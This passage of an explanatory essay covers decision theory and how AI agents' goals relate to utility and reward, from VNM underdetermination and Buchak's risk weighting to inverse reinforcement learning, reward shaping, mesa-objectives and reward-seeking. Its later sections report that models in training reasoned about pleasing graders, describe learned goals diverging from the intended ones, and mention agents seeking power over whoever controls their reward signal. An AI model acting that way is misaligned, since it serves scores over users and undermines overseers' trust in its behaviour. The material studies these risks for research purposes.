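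Suppose a second robot stores 1 for on time, 0.64 for late and 0 for broken, and takes the square root of each number before averaging. The slow road then scores √0.64 = 0.8 and the fast road scores 0.75 × √1 + 0.25 × √0 = 0.75, so it takes the slow road, like a robot that stores 1, 0.8 and 0 and averages them directly. The two robots agree about every lottery. The method returns 0.8 for a late parcel in both cases, but only one of the robots stores that number. The same thing happens with any one-to-one conversion of the utilities, if the robot stores the converted numbers and undoes the conversion before averaging. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several different accounts of what produced it. Here the evidence is the complete record of an agent's choices.

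The best-known argument of this kind is about belief. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that an agent whose choices fit a probability function p also fits a function such as c = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 and breaks the laws of probability. The choices stay the same if we change the rule for combining belief and utility so that each outcome contributes c × u − u instead of p × u. On the fast road, an on-time delivery has p = 0.75 and c = 7.75, so the road scores 7.75 × 1 − 1 = 6.75, and the broken parcel adds nothing. The slow road makes the parcel late for certain, so c = 10 and the score is 10 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 7.2. Both scores are nine times the usual ones, so the robot still takes the slow road.

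Zynda suggested that a realist should accept as real only what all such alternatives have in common, which seems to be just the order of events from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this is too little. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might think longer about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being an alien. This is probably because your confidence differs hugely in the first case and barely in the second. An ordering can't show the size of those differences. Zynda wasn't discussing utility, but extending his test to it causes an equally serious loss. It leaves only an order of outcomes, like the ordinalists' ranking of tea, coffee and milk, which can't guide a choice under uncertainty.

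### Which differences in stored numbers are real

Elliott's undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* traces the trouble to Zynda's test. We could record the lengths of a 1-metre rod and a 2-metre rod as 10 and 100 on another scale, by raising 10 to the power of the length in metres. Laid end to end, the rods measure 3 metres on the ordinary scale and 1,000 on the new one, so we add lengths in metres but multiply them on the new scale. The scales don't share addition, yet addition means something real in metres. What a number means depends on the whole system for recording the quantity, and when we change the system we have to rewrite the laws that use it.

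Elliott uses this to separate three kinds of realism about degrees of belief. Under *numerical realism*, at most one set of numbers is correct. Under *scalar realism*, the rule for combining belief and utility is fixed, and sets of numbers that give the same preferences under that rule are equivalent. Equivalent sets can differ by a positive constant multiplier for belief, and in their zero and unit for utility. Under *structural realism*, Elliott's own view, the rule can also change along with the numbers, so Zynda's c is another way of writing p.

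Without a limit, structural realism would count any two agents with the same preferences as internally the same. Elliott's criterion compares whole theories of choice. It requires each quantity in one theory to correspond to a quantity in the other by a fixed, one-to-one conversion of its numbers. If beliefs and utilities are independent in one theory, so that any admissible belief function can go with any admissible utility function, their counterparts in the other must be independent too. Corresponding pairs of belief and utility functions must also give the same preferences.

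One of Elliott's examples, which is easy to build into a robot, fails this test. Suppose the chance that the fast road is rough enough to break a parcel is 0.25. A third robot wrongly believes that it is 0.5, and multiplies the value of every outcome by 1.5 if the fast road is smooth and by 0.5 if it is rough. The fast road scores 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75. The slow road makes the parcel late in either case and scores 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The weights exactly cancel the mistaken belief. No single conversion could turn ordinary utilities into this robot's values, because the value of a late parcel depends on whether the fast road is smooth or rough, even when the robot takes the slow road.

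Elliott's examples of equivalent theories convert only the numbers for belief, but the definition covers any quantity, so we can also apply it to the robot that takes square roots. The four robots in the table always make the same choices. One stores 1, 0.8 and 0, believes the correct probabilities and averages directly, and the table compares the other three with it.

| What the robot stores and does | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
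|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores 120, 100, 20 and averages | different | same | same | same |
| Stores 1, 0.64, 0 and averages the square roots | different | different | same | same |
| Has a wrong belief and weights that cancel it | different | different | different | same |

As Elliott notes, hardly anyone holds numerical realism about utility, because decision theorists already treat the zero and unit as arbitrary. Realism has the most to offer in the bottom row. Suppose an engineer discovers the robot's mistaken belief and corrects it to 0.25, leaving the weights alone. The fast road now scores 0.75 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.125, while the slow road scores 0.8 × (0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1. Correcting the belief makes the robot switch to the road that breaks more parcels. A constructivist can describe the robot's preferences before and after the correction, but could not have predicted the change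 from the earlier preferences. A realist who knew its weights and beliefs could have predicted the switch and warned the engineer.

The original robot, with its points table of 10, 6 and 0 and its safety routine, is harder to classify. No fixed conversion turns the table's points into u. If a parcel left at the wrong address also scored 0 points, it would have the same stored number as a broken one but a higher utility, because the routine penalises only breakages. So the table alone is not the VNM function in another notation, though the table and the routine together could be. Elliott allows a similar reading for belief, in which two components together make up what a simpler theory represents as one degree of belief.

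### How much an agent wants something and how much it will risk

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak gives a human counterpart to the safety routine. She imagines two people who would each rather have $50 than toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much out of the second $50 as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that the first $50 adds more utility than the second, which fits what Alice wants but not what Bob wants.

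Bob's caution may be consistent with the axioms. Suppose he wants each extra dollar as much as the last, and ranks gambles by the average square root of the prize. The coin toss scores (√0 + √100)/2 = 5 and the sure $50 scores √50, or about 7.1. Bob satisfies all four axioms, and his VNM function is the square root. Its curve comes entirely from his attitude to risk. In another person, the same curve could come entirely from wanting each extra dollar less, and in most people it presumably comes from both. VNM utility therefore needn't measure the strength of a desire, even in an agent that never violates an axiom.

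Bob might also be cautious in the way that Buchak defends as rational, which expected utility theory can't represent. A gamble's value is then its worst result plus the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting it. If x₂ is at least as good as x₁ and has probability p, the gamble is worth

u(x₁) + r(p)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and Bob's utility is linear in money, the coin toss is worth 0.25 × 100 to him, the same as $25. In Buchak's account, r is separate from Bob's beliefs and desires and represents how he goes about getting what he wants, in particular how willing he is to give up a secure minimum for the chance of something better.

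A pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais seems to require something like r. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utilities for the three prizes fit both preferences under expected utility, but Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² can fit both. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. In the second, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901.

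A wrong guess about why Bob turned down the coin toss can lead to wrong predictions, even if a constructivist doesn't care about his reasons. Buchak cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about people who, however rich they are, refuse a fair coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing utility explains the refusal, they must also refuse a toss between losing $1,000 and gaining money, no matter how much. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so caution about small bets probably has some other source.

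This leaves realists to choose which internal quantity to call utility. If an agent stores how much it wants each outcome and applies its caution separately, its desires are real and help cause its choices, but it doesn't maximise their average. A realist could then call the points table the robot's utility function and treat u, the function that fits its choices, as only a description of the table and the routine working together. A realist who reserves the word "utility" for whatever the agent averages would disagree, though the two would agree about every part of the robot.

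In a 1954 article, Daniel Ellsberg compared the older notion of "measurable utility", as felt satisfaction, with the newer one. In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin named the two ideas *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad an outcome feels, and *decision utility*, which is the weight it has in a person's choices. For someone who keeps buying lottery tickets but never enjoys them, the tickets have high decision utility and low experienced utility. Realism is compatible with either idea, but only decision utility is a candidate for the VNM function.

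### One policy, many goals

Caution is only one of the things that can make an agent's actions differ from what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent all of them with a single unknown, the *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system watches a person and tries to infer their reward function. To make this task as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

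Even then, no reward function is ruled out. For any reward function R and any policy π, some planner turns R into π, if only the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. They give three pairs that fit any policy at all:

- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for everything else;
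- a planner that always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that ignores reward and simply produces the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.

The rewards in the first pair are constructed in the same way as Shah's reward for the twitching robot. More sensible pairs have mirror images too. If a planner with reward R produces some policy, a planner exactly as skilful at getting the opposite of its reward produces the same policy with reward −R. The delivery robot may be choosing the road with the highest average of 1, 0.8 and 0, or the road with the lowest average of −1, −0.8 and 0, because it would take the slow road in both cases.

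Some ambiguities in reward functions are harmless, as when a change of scale leaves the preference order alone. Others go away if we watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the planner is neither harmless nor removable by such observation. In physics, similar ambiguity would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two, observes that when two theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either. But the ambiguity matters to an assistant that has to help the delivery robot's customer. The customer's behaviour fits both a wish for intact parcels and a wish for broken ones, and the assistant has to do opposite things depending on which is right.

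Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the danger using a result by Everitt and colleagues. An assistant's *regret* is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus the total that its own policy earns. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function. This bound describes the worst case and assumes that no reward function has been excluded.

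The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, the same test that justified assigning a utility function to the chess program but not to the twitching robot. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. A pair that fits the policy can't be much simpler than the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy in one short step. Each of the three artificial pairs takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so all three are about as simple as any explanation that fits the policy can be. A reasonable account of the person has to include more information, such as which choices are mistakes. The mirror image of that account adds only a couple of minus signs, so preferring simplicity doesn't help us choose between those two either.

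This part of the result is less secure than the theorem about possible planners. One could invent a programming language in which the reasonable account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their claims about simplicity only semi-formally, for "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. Simplicity is still useful for prediction, but we can't use it to determine whether the chess program wants to win or wants to lose and is bad at it.

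A constructivist would find that last distinction empty. If utility only describes preferences, no agent can reliably prefer what has less utility for it. The puzzle arises only for people who think an agent can want one thing and choose another, as most people do when they talk about human beings.

### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system that learns goals from behaviour needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. Researchers had long made such assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This allows for random mistakes, but when people repeatedly make the same mistake, the system begins to treat it as something they want. Other researchers have assumed a short list of possible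 biases, such as short-sighted planning or an excessive preference for the present, and inferred the biases and the goals together. Another proposal is to treat apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited computing power in the environments of our ancestors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

Engineers can also inspect and change the numbers an AI agent stores. Suppose they find 1, 0.8 and 0 in the robot and lower the middle number to 0.6. If the robot averages these numbers and maximises, it will switch to the fast road, because that road's score of 0.75 is now the higher one. If it ignores them, as the robot with the saved list ignores its table, its choice will stay the same. The edit therefore distinguishes a planner that uses the reward from one that doesn't, which observation alone could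 not do. It also makes realism testable, because the claim that a stored quantity is the agent's utility now implies something about what happens when we alter it.

The method assumes that the agent has a separate part that engineers can edit. The robot with only a threshold for breakage risk has no such part, so a realist should probably say that it has no utility function, even though u fits its choices perfectly. Nobody has labelled the parts of a trained neural network, so researchers must first find a candidate part with a probe and then test it by steering.

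Editing is less decisive for the mirror-image problem. It can show that a robot picks the road with the lowest average of −1, −0.8 and 0, but a programmer would simply call those numbers costs. If we extend Elliott's structural realism to this case, it supports the programmer's reading, because changing every sign and minimising instead of maximising is only another notation. To say that the robot really *wants* the high numbers and keeps failing to get them, we would need evidence beyond its choice of roads, such as its reporting deliveries as failures or trying to repair its own planner. We would also have to assume that such reports and repairs are better evidence of its goals than its driving is. People routinely make assumptions like this about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which they could hardly do unless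 they already shared normative assumptions.

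## The view that stored values are tools for an objective outside the agent

On the third view, utility belongs to the delivery company, which wants parcels to arrive whole and on time. The points table, the safety routine and everything else in the robot are ways of getting more of that utility. The company's engineer can therefore store whatever numbers make the robot work best, even if they look nothing like the company's own utilities. Constructivists and realists, by contrast, both start from the robot's preferences, though they disagree about its utility function.

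### The designer's problem

Russell and Subramanian formalize this view in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They describe an agent from the outside, as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. A program running on a particular machine produces that function. Their utility function U assigns a number to each possible history of the world. They place U outside both the agent and its environment because it defines the problem the designer has to solve. An agent may contain a representation of U but doesn't need one.

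The designer uses U to compare programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of the history that results when program l runs on machine M in environment E, or the average utility if the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

The limit on what M can run makes a large difference. A perfect chess player would always make the move with the highest expected score, but no program on an ordinary computer can find that move in time. A program that searches every line of play to the end has an excellent objective but plays terribly, because it takes perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the best move and loses on the clock.

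Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and drops each letter into a bin. The machine jams if a letter arrives before it has dealt with the previous one. Suppose it can run three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have an average usefulness to the post office of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a new letter arrives every six seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. Russell and Subramanian prove that for any known deadline, the best program is the single most useful procedure that finishes in time. The designer needs the three usefulness figures to pick the program, but the finished sorter doesn't need them because it has only one procedure. With a processor twice as fast, the 7-second procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds and become the best choice, although the post office's objective would be the same.

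U is not necessarily the VNM function of the agent that serves it. U represents the preferences of the post office, which chooses among programs, while an agent's VNM function must fit the agent's own choices. Even the best available program can make choices that its designer would not. The delivery robot may be the best one the company can build with the hardware it has, but it values late parcels less than the company does, so its choices fit its own utility function rather than the company's.

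### Giving a limited agent a different objective

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) questioned whether a planning agent should pursue its designer's objective. They separated the *objective reward*, by which the designer judges the agent, from the *internal reward*, which the agent tries to maximise, and pointed out that most research on reinforcement learning treats them as the same thing. They expected a limited agent to do better on the objective reward if its internal reward was suitably different.

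One of their experiments used a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until eaten. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. The bird can plan almost without limit, using a statistical model of what each action leads to, but it sees a worm only when it is on the same square. It cannot remember which corridors it has just checked, because its model treats the current observation as the complete state of the environment.

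The researchers tried internal rewards of the form

a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. They searched for the best a and b by simulating birds with different weights and counting the worms they ate, and settled on a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. The table gives the averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each, with the last column worked out from the middle one.

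| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bird that plans for worms | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Bird that moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because, after finding a worm at the end of one corridor, its model gave it a reason to go back there but not to go anywhere else. The next worm was in another corridor, so the bird kept returning to an empty square. The reward for doing neglected things made up for the missing memory by sending the bird around all three corridors.

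The researchers tuned the two weights to this tiny world. An engineer who could give the bird a memory should do that instead, as the bottom row shows. In a related experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues found that a reward different from the designer's gave no benefit at a depth of zero, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at a depth of eight or more, where planning for worms already gives the best possible result. They conjectured that an agent with no limits would never need a different reward. If so, the difference between the two rewards corrects for a particular weakness in the agent, and an agent with another weakness would need a different correction.

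By the bird's internal reward, an action it has neglected for a long time is worth about 6.7 worms (0.989 / 0.147). So far as the bird's choices fit a VNM function, they fit one that puts novelty well above food, while the designer's function counts only food. The design works because of this difference, but anyone who inferred the designer's goals from the bird's stored values would get them badly wrong.

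A corrective reward depends on the designer's beliefs about the agent and its surroundings being accurate. If engineers later gave the bird a memory but left its reward unchanged, it would keep wandering when it could walk straight to the worm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a similar problem with the rewards people write or teach. These rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about, and an agent that maximises the mixture treats some of the means as ends.

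Trying out every reward in simulation is impractical for larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the agent's internal reward in small steps while the agent was running, in whichever direction improved the designer's objective. The same framework can apply to animals, with evolution in the designer's place. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat reproductive success as the outside standard and ask which built-in rewards would lead to it across a range of environments. For example, an animal that enjoys exploring can benefit from doing so without having any idea of reproductive success.

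### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

The bird's novelty reward changes what counts as a good policy, which can easily hurt, so a designer has to test whether the change helps. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a system that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

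A small example in the slides shows why. The bicycle moves along a row of places. Each step has a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. The bicycle can repeat this forever and collect more than 100 without reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 whenever the bicycle goes back. A step back then earns −4, and the round trip earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

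Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every situation s, in any way at all. Whenever the agent goes from s to the next situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. We can see why this is safe by adding up the extra rewards over a whole run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

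[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same happens with every later situation except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer gives the end of the run a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the rewards is sure to preserve the best policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

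A good potential can greatly help an agent that can't see far ahead. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Going right gives 0, then a reward of 10 on the next step, which ends the run. Going right is much better, since it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but an agent that looks only one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes left.

Now let the potential of each situation be its true value, the most an agent can earn from there. The potential is then 9 at the start, 10 after going right and 0 at the end.

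| Step | Ordinary reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −8 |
| Right from the start | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| The step after going right | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The short-sighted agent now compares −8 with 0 and goes right. A far-sighted agent would have gone right anyway, because it used to compare 1 with 9. Both of its totals have fallen by 9, to −8 and 0, so the gap between them is still 8.

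In this example, the stored −8 is the difference between the 1 the agent would collect on the left and the 9 it would give up. It doesn't represent anything bad that happens on the left. With true values as potentials, the reward for a step measures how much the agent loses by taking that step instead of the best one, so looking one step ahead is enough. Klassen notes that the best total from every situation is then zero, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew all the true values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the designer makes a rough estimate, such as the remaining distance to the goal.

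The VNM theorem leaves an agent only a choice of zero and unit, but it applies to outcomes, which here are whole runs. The numbers in the table are consistent with it. For whole runs from the same starting point, the new totals are the old totals minus 9, which only moves the zero. The rewards for single steps can change much more freely, because many different sets of step rewards produce the same ranking of runs. If a machine with the rewards 1, 0 and 10 and a machine with the rewards −8, 0 and 0 both plan to the end, they have the same VNM function for runs from that start, though an engineer who saw only the rewards might think the machines had opposite goals.

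### When rewards can express a utility function

So far, we have assumed that the designer's objective can be expressed as rewards for single steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. His *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

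A goal can be treated as a preference order over lotteries of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the order meets the four VNM axioms, some utility function u represents it. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount the step adds to the history's utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent, or whoever sends it the rewards, would need a complete memory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

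A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history, or lottery of histories, that begins with t and continues with A. In its simplest form, the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- an even chance of t·A or B;
- an even chance of t·B or A.

In both cases the agent gets A or B with equal probability, and it has a one-half chance of having to go through t first. The axiom rules out caring about which of the two comes after t. Bowling and colleagues use a more general version, in which a step can also reduce the importance of what follows it. They prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if we can write

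u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from one step to another. The familiar fixed discount is the case in which γ(t) is always the same.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) reach a similar result by adding conditions one at a time. The weakest is *memorylessness*, which means that how an agent reached a situation doesn't affect how it ranks the possible futures from there. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it, and the multiplier can be greater than 1. A stronger condition, *additivity*, fixes every multiplier at 1, so utility is the sum of rewards. The strongest applies to goals for which only the final position matters, as in chess or tennis but not figure skating. The utility of a run is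 then Φ(end) − Φ(start), which has the same form as the extra reward in the previous section when γ = 1.

Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. Suppose the city asks the delivery company to spread the wear on its roads, so that out of every two deliveries one should use the fast road and one the slow road, in either order. This goal satisfies the VNM axioms, since we can assign 1 to the mixed pairs and 0 to the others. Suppose also that the fork looks the same to the robot each time. After a first trip on the fast road, the slow road has to score higher:

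r(fast) + γ(fast)·r(slow) > r(fast) + γ(fast)·r(fast).

This is possible only if r(slow) is greater than r(fast). After a first trip on the slow road, the same reasoning requires r(fast) to be greater than r(slow), so no Markov reward can express the goal. The right choice depends on the previous one, so the goal isn't memoryless. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with the same structure, which David Abel and others had used as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the situation. If the robot records the last road it used, the designer can reward it for using the other one.

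Extra memory doesn't help with goals that violate the VNM axioms. Suppose the company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of broken parcels is at most 0.5. Plan A makes five deliveries and breaks nothing. Plan B makes ten deliveries and breaks one parcel, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Suppose there is also a one-half chance that rain will cancel the day's work. Plan A now gives 2.5 expected deliveries and no breakages. Plan B gives five expected deliveries and 0.5 expected breakages, which is within the limit, so the company prefers B. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both plans has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of such a limit and show that it can violate continuity too. *Constrained* goals like this are common in engineering, and in general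 no reward function or VNM function expresses them.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a designer who uses a reward signal rules out any goal whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. A company that cannot say how many late parcels would be as bad as one injured cyclist must still choose a number before training can begin. That number may reflect the method's requirements more than the company's beliefs.

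The designer's preferences can also depend on things the agent never observes. The company may learn of a broken vase when the customer complains, while the robot has only seen a closed box. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on the designer's observations instead of the agent's, so the agent may receive a reward it could not work out itself. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences, and the theorem implies nothing about the agent's.

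### Objectives that nobody wrote

In all these examples, designers wrote the values or at least chose the formula. In a system trained by reinforcement learning, they may write only the reward, and training determines what the finished network contains. The network may then have values of its own that nobody chose.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced terms for three kinds of objective. The *base objective* is the standard that the training process uses to select a network, such as reward. A trained network may itself work by searching for actions or plans that do well by some standard, and that standard is its *internal objective*, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. A trained network's *behavioural objective* is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour.

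A game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 shows why one needs all three terms. The agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. The base objective was collecting the coin, and the behavioural objective was something like reaching the right-hand side. The internal objective is harder to determine. The network might represent the end of the level as a destination and look for a route there. Or it might have only habits, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, and no internal objective, like the delivery robot with only a threshold for breakages.

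If running right always leads to the coin during training, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. Telling them apart requires putting the coin elsewhere. Training favours networks that score well on the base objective in the situations it includes. Hubinger and colleagues emphasise that if a network has an internal objective, that objective determines what the network does in other situations.

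Their other illustration is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Yet people pursue food, friendship and music, and many choose to have no children. The bird in the corridors also had an objective different from its designers' own, but they chose that difference because it would help. Nobody chooses the difference between a base objective and an internal one, so it could be helpful, harmless or disastrous.

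The behavioural objective is the closest of the three to a VNM function, because both depend on what the system does. It is only as definite as the method used to infer it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any method that infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about how the system turns goals into actions. If the game-playing agent were a clumsy coin-seeker, its goal would be the coin, and running past it would be a mistake. Most people would reject that reading because the agent gets around obstacles skilfully before running past the coin, but that assumes its skill is evidence of its goal.

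### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disagrees with the many descriptions of reinforcement learning that suggest the system wants reward. In his view, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A reward for picking up rubbish, for example, strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as those for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away. He thinks it is usually a mistake to treat the reward as expressing how good it is for the rubbish to be in the bin.

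Suppose the robot's network has only one adjustable number, w, and the robot takes the slow road with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At the beginning w = 0, so p = 0.5. The robot takes the slow road and earns a reward of 0.8. A simple version of a common training rule, the *policy gradient*, then increases w by the reward times (1 − p), which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This raises the probability of taking the slow road to about 0.60. The training program used the reward only once, to calculate how far to move w. The finished robot contains w = 0.4, but not the reward or any representation of being rewarded.

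Turner concludes that reward is not a kind of utility function, since it changes a network and does not express how good an outcome is. Turner also concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The example supports the first conclusion well, at least for systems trained in this way. The second is a prediction about what training will produce, and the mechanism doesn't settle it. If the computations that lead to reward include working out what will earn reward and then doing it, training will strengthen those too.

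The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection, which the writer Gwern made in reply to Turner, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. The claim is hard to dispute for some designs. The bird in the corridors stores a reward formula and plans to maximise it, so its internal reward is its goal. A system that learns a value function and acts on it is an intermediate case, because it may never represent the reward signal as something in the world that it could get hold of.

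The clearest case of an agent that aims at reward is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to agents that assign a utility to each possible history of actions and observations, with the sum of rewards as one special case. Part of their motive is safety, because an agent that maximises an outside signal would arguably try to gain power over whoever controls the signal, no matter how carefully they assign rewards. Designers who can specify the utility function directly at least have a chance to choose a goal other than the signal.

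In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes a third role for reward signals, as evidence about an underlying value that is the agent's real target. A person who wants a donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without eating anything or receiving any reward. If an agent built on this principle could recognise forged reward signals, it would gain nothing by tampering with its own, because a forged signal is not evidence about the underlying value.

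Experiments can test which of these descriptions fits large language models. During training, an automated *grader* often scores a model's answers, and the score serves as the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that aims at the grader's judgement instead of the behaviour its designers intended. It cites 2026 work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya and by Anthropic, which found that at some stages of training, several of the most capable models reasoned explicitly, without being prompted to, about what the grader would score highly.

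These findings count against any view on which reward only shapes habits and the model never thinks about it. They don't show that the score is the model's ultimate goal. A student may think about the examiner because she only wants marks, or because she wants to become a doctor and has to pass. The models were also still in training and may have changed before release.

A model can also mention the grader without acting because of it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which examines models that trainers have rewarded for misbehaving, distinguishes the two. In one of its tests, the user claims to be one of the model's graders and then makes a request. A second model reads the first one's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the scoring as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. Only giving the grader or the scoring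 as a reason is direct evidence of reward-seeking, and even then the reason the model wrote may not be what caused its behavior.

Stronger evidence would come from changing what a model believes about the grader while keeping the user's request the same. If the model learns that the grader prefers flattery, a reward-seeker should start to flatter, while a model that cares about the user should give much the same answer as before. This test works like editing the robot's stored number for a late parcel and watching which road it takes. If a model's answers matched the grader's preferences every time those conflicted with the user's interests, its choices would fit a utility function over scores. The score would then be the model's own VNM utility, although its trainers had introduced it only as a tool for getting helpful answers.

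## The view that capable agents will come to store their utility function

Engineers can build the delivery robot around a points table, a threshold or a trained network, and none of these has to contain the function u that fits the robot's choices. A fourth view holds that this is true only of simple machines, and that once agents are capable enough to redesign themselves, they will work out their utility function and write it down.

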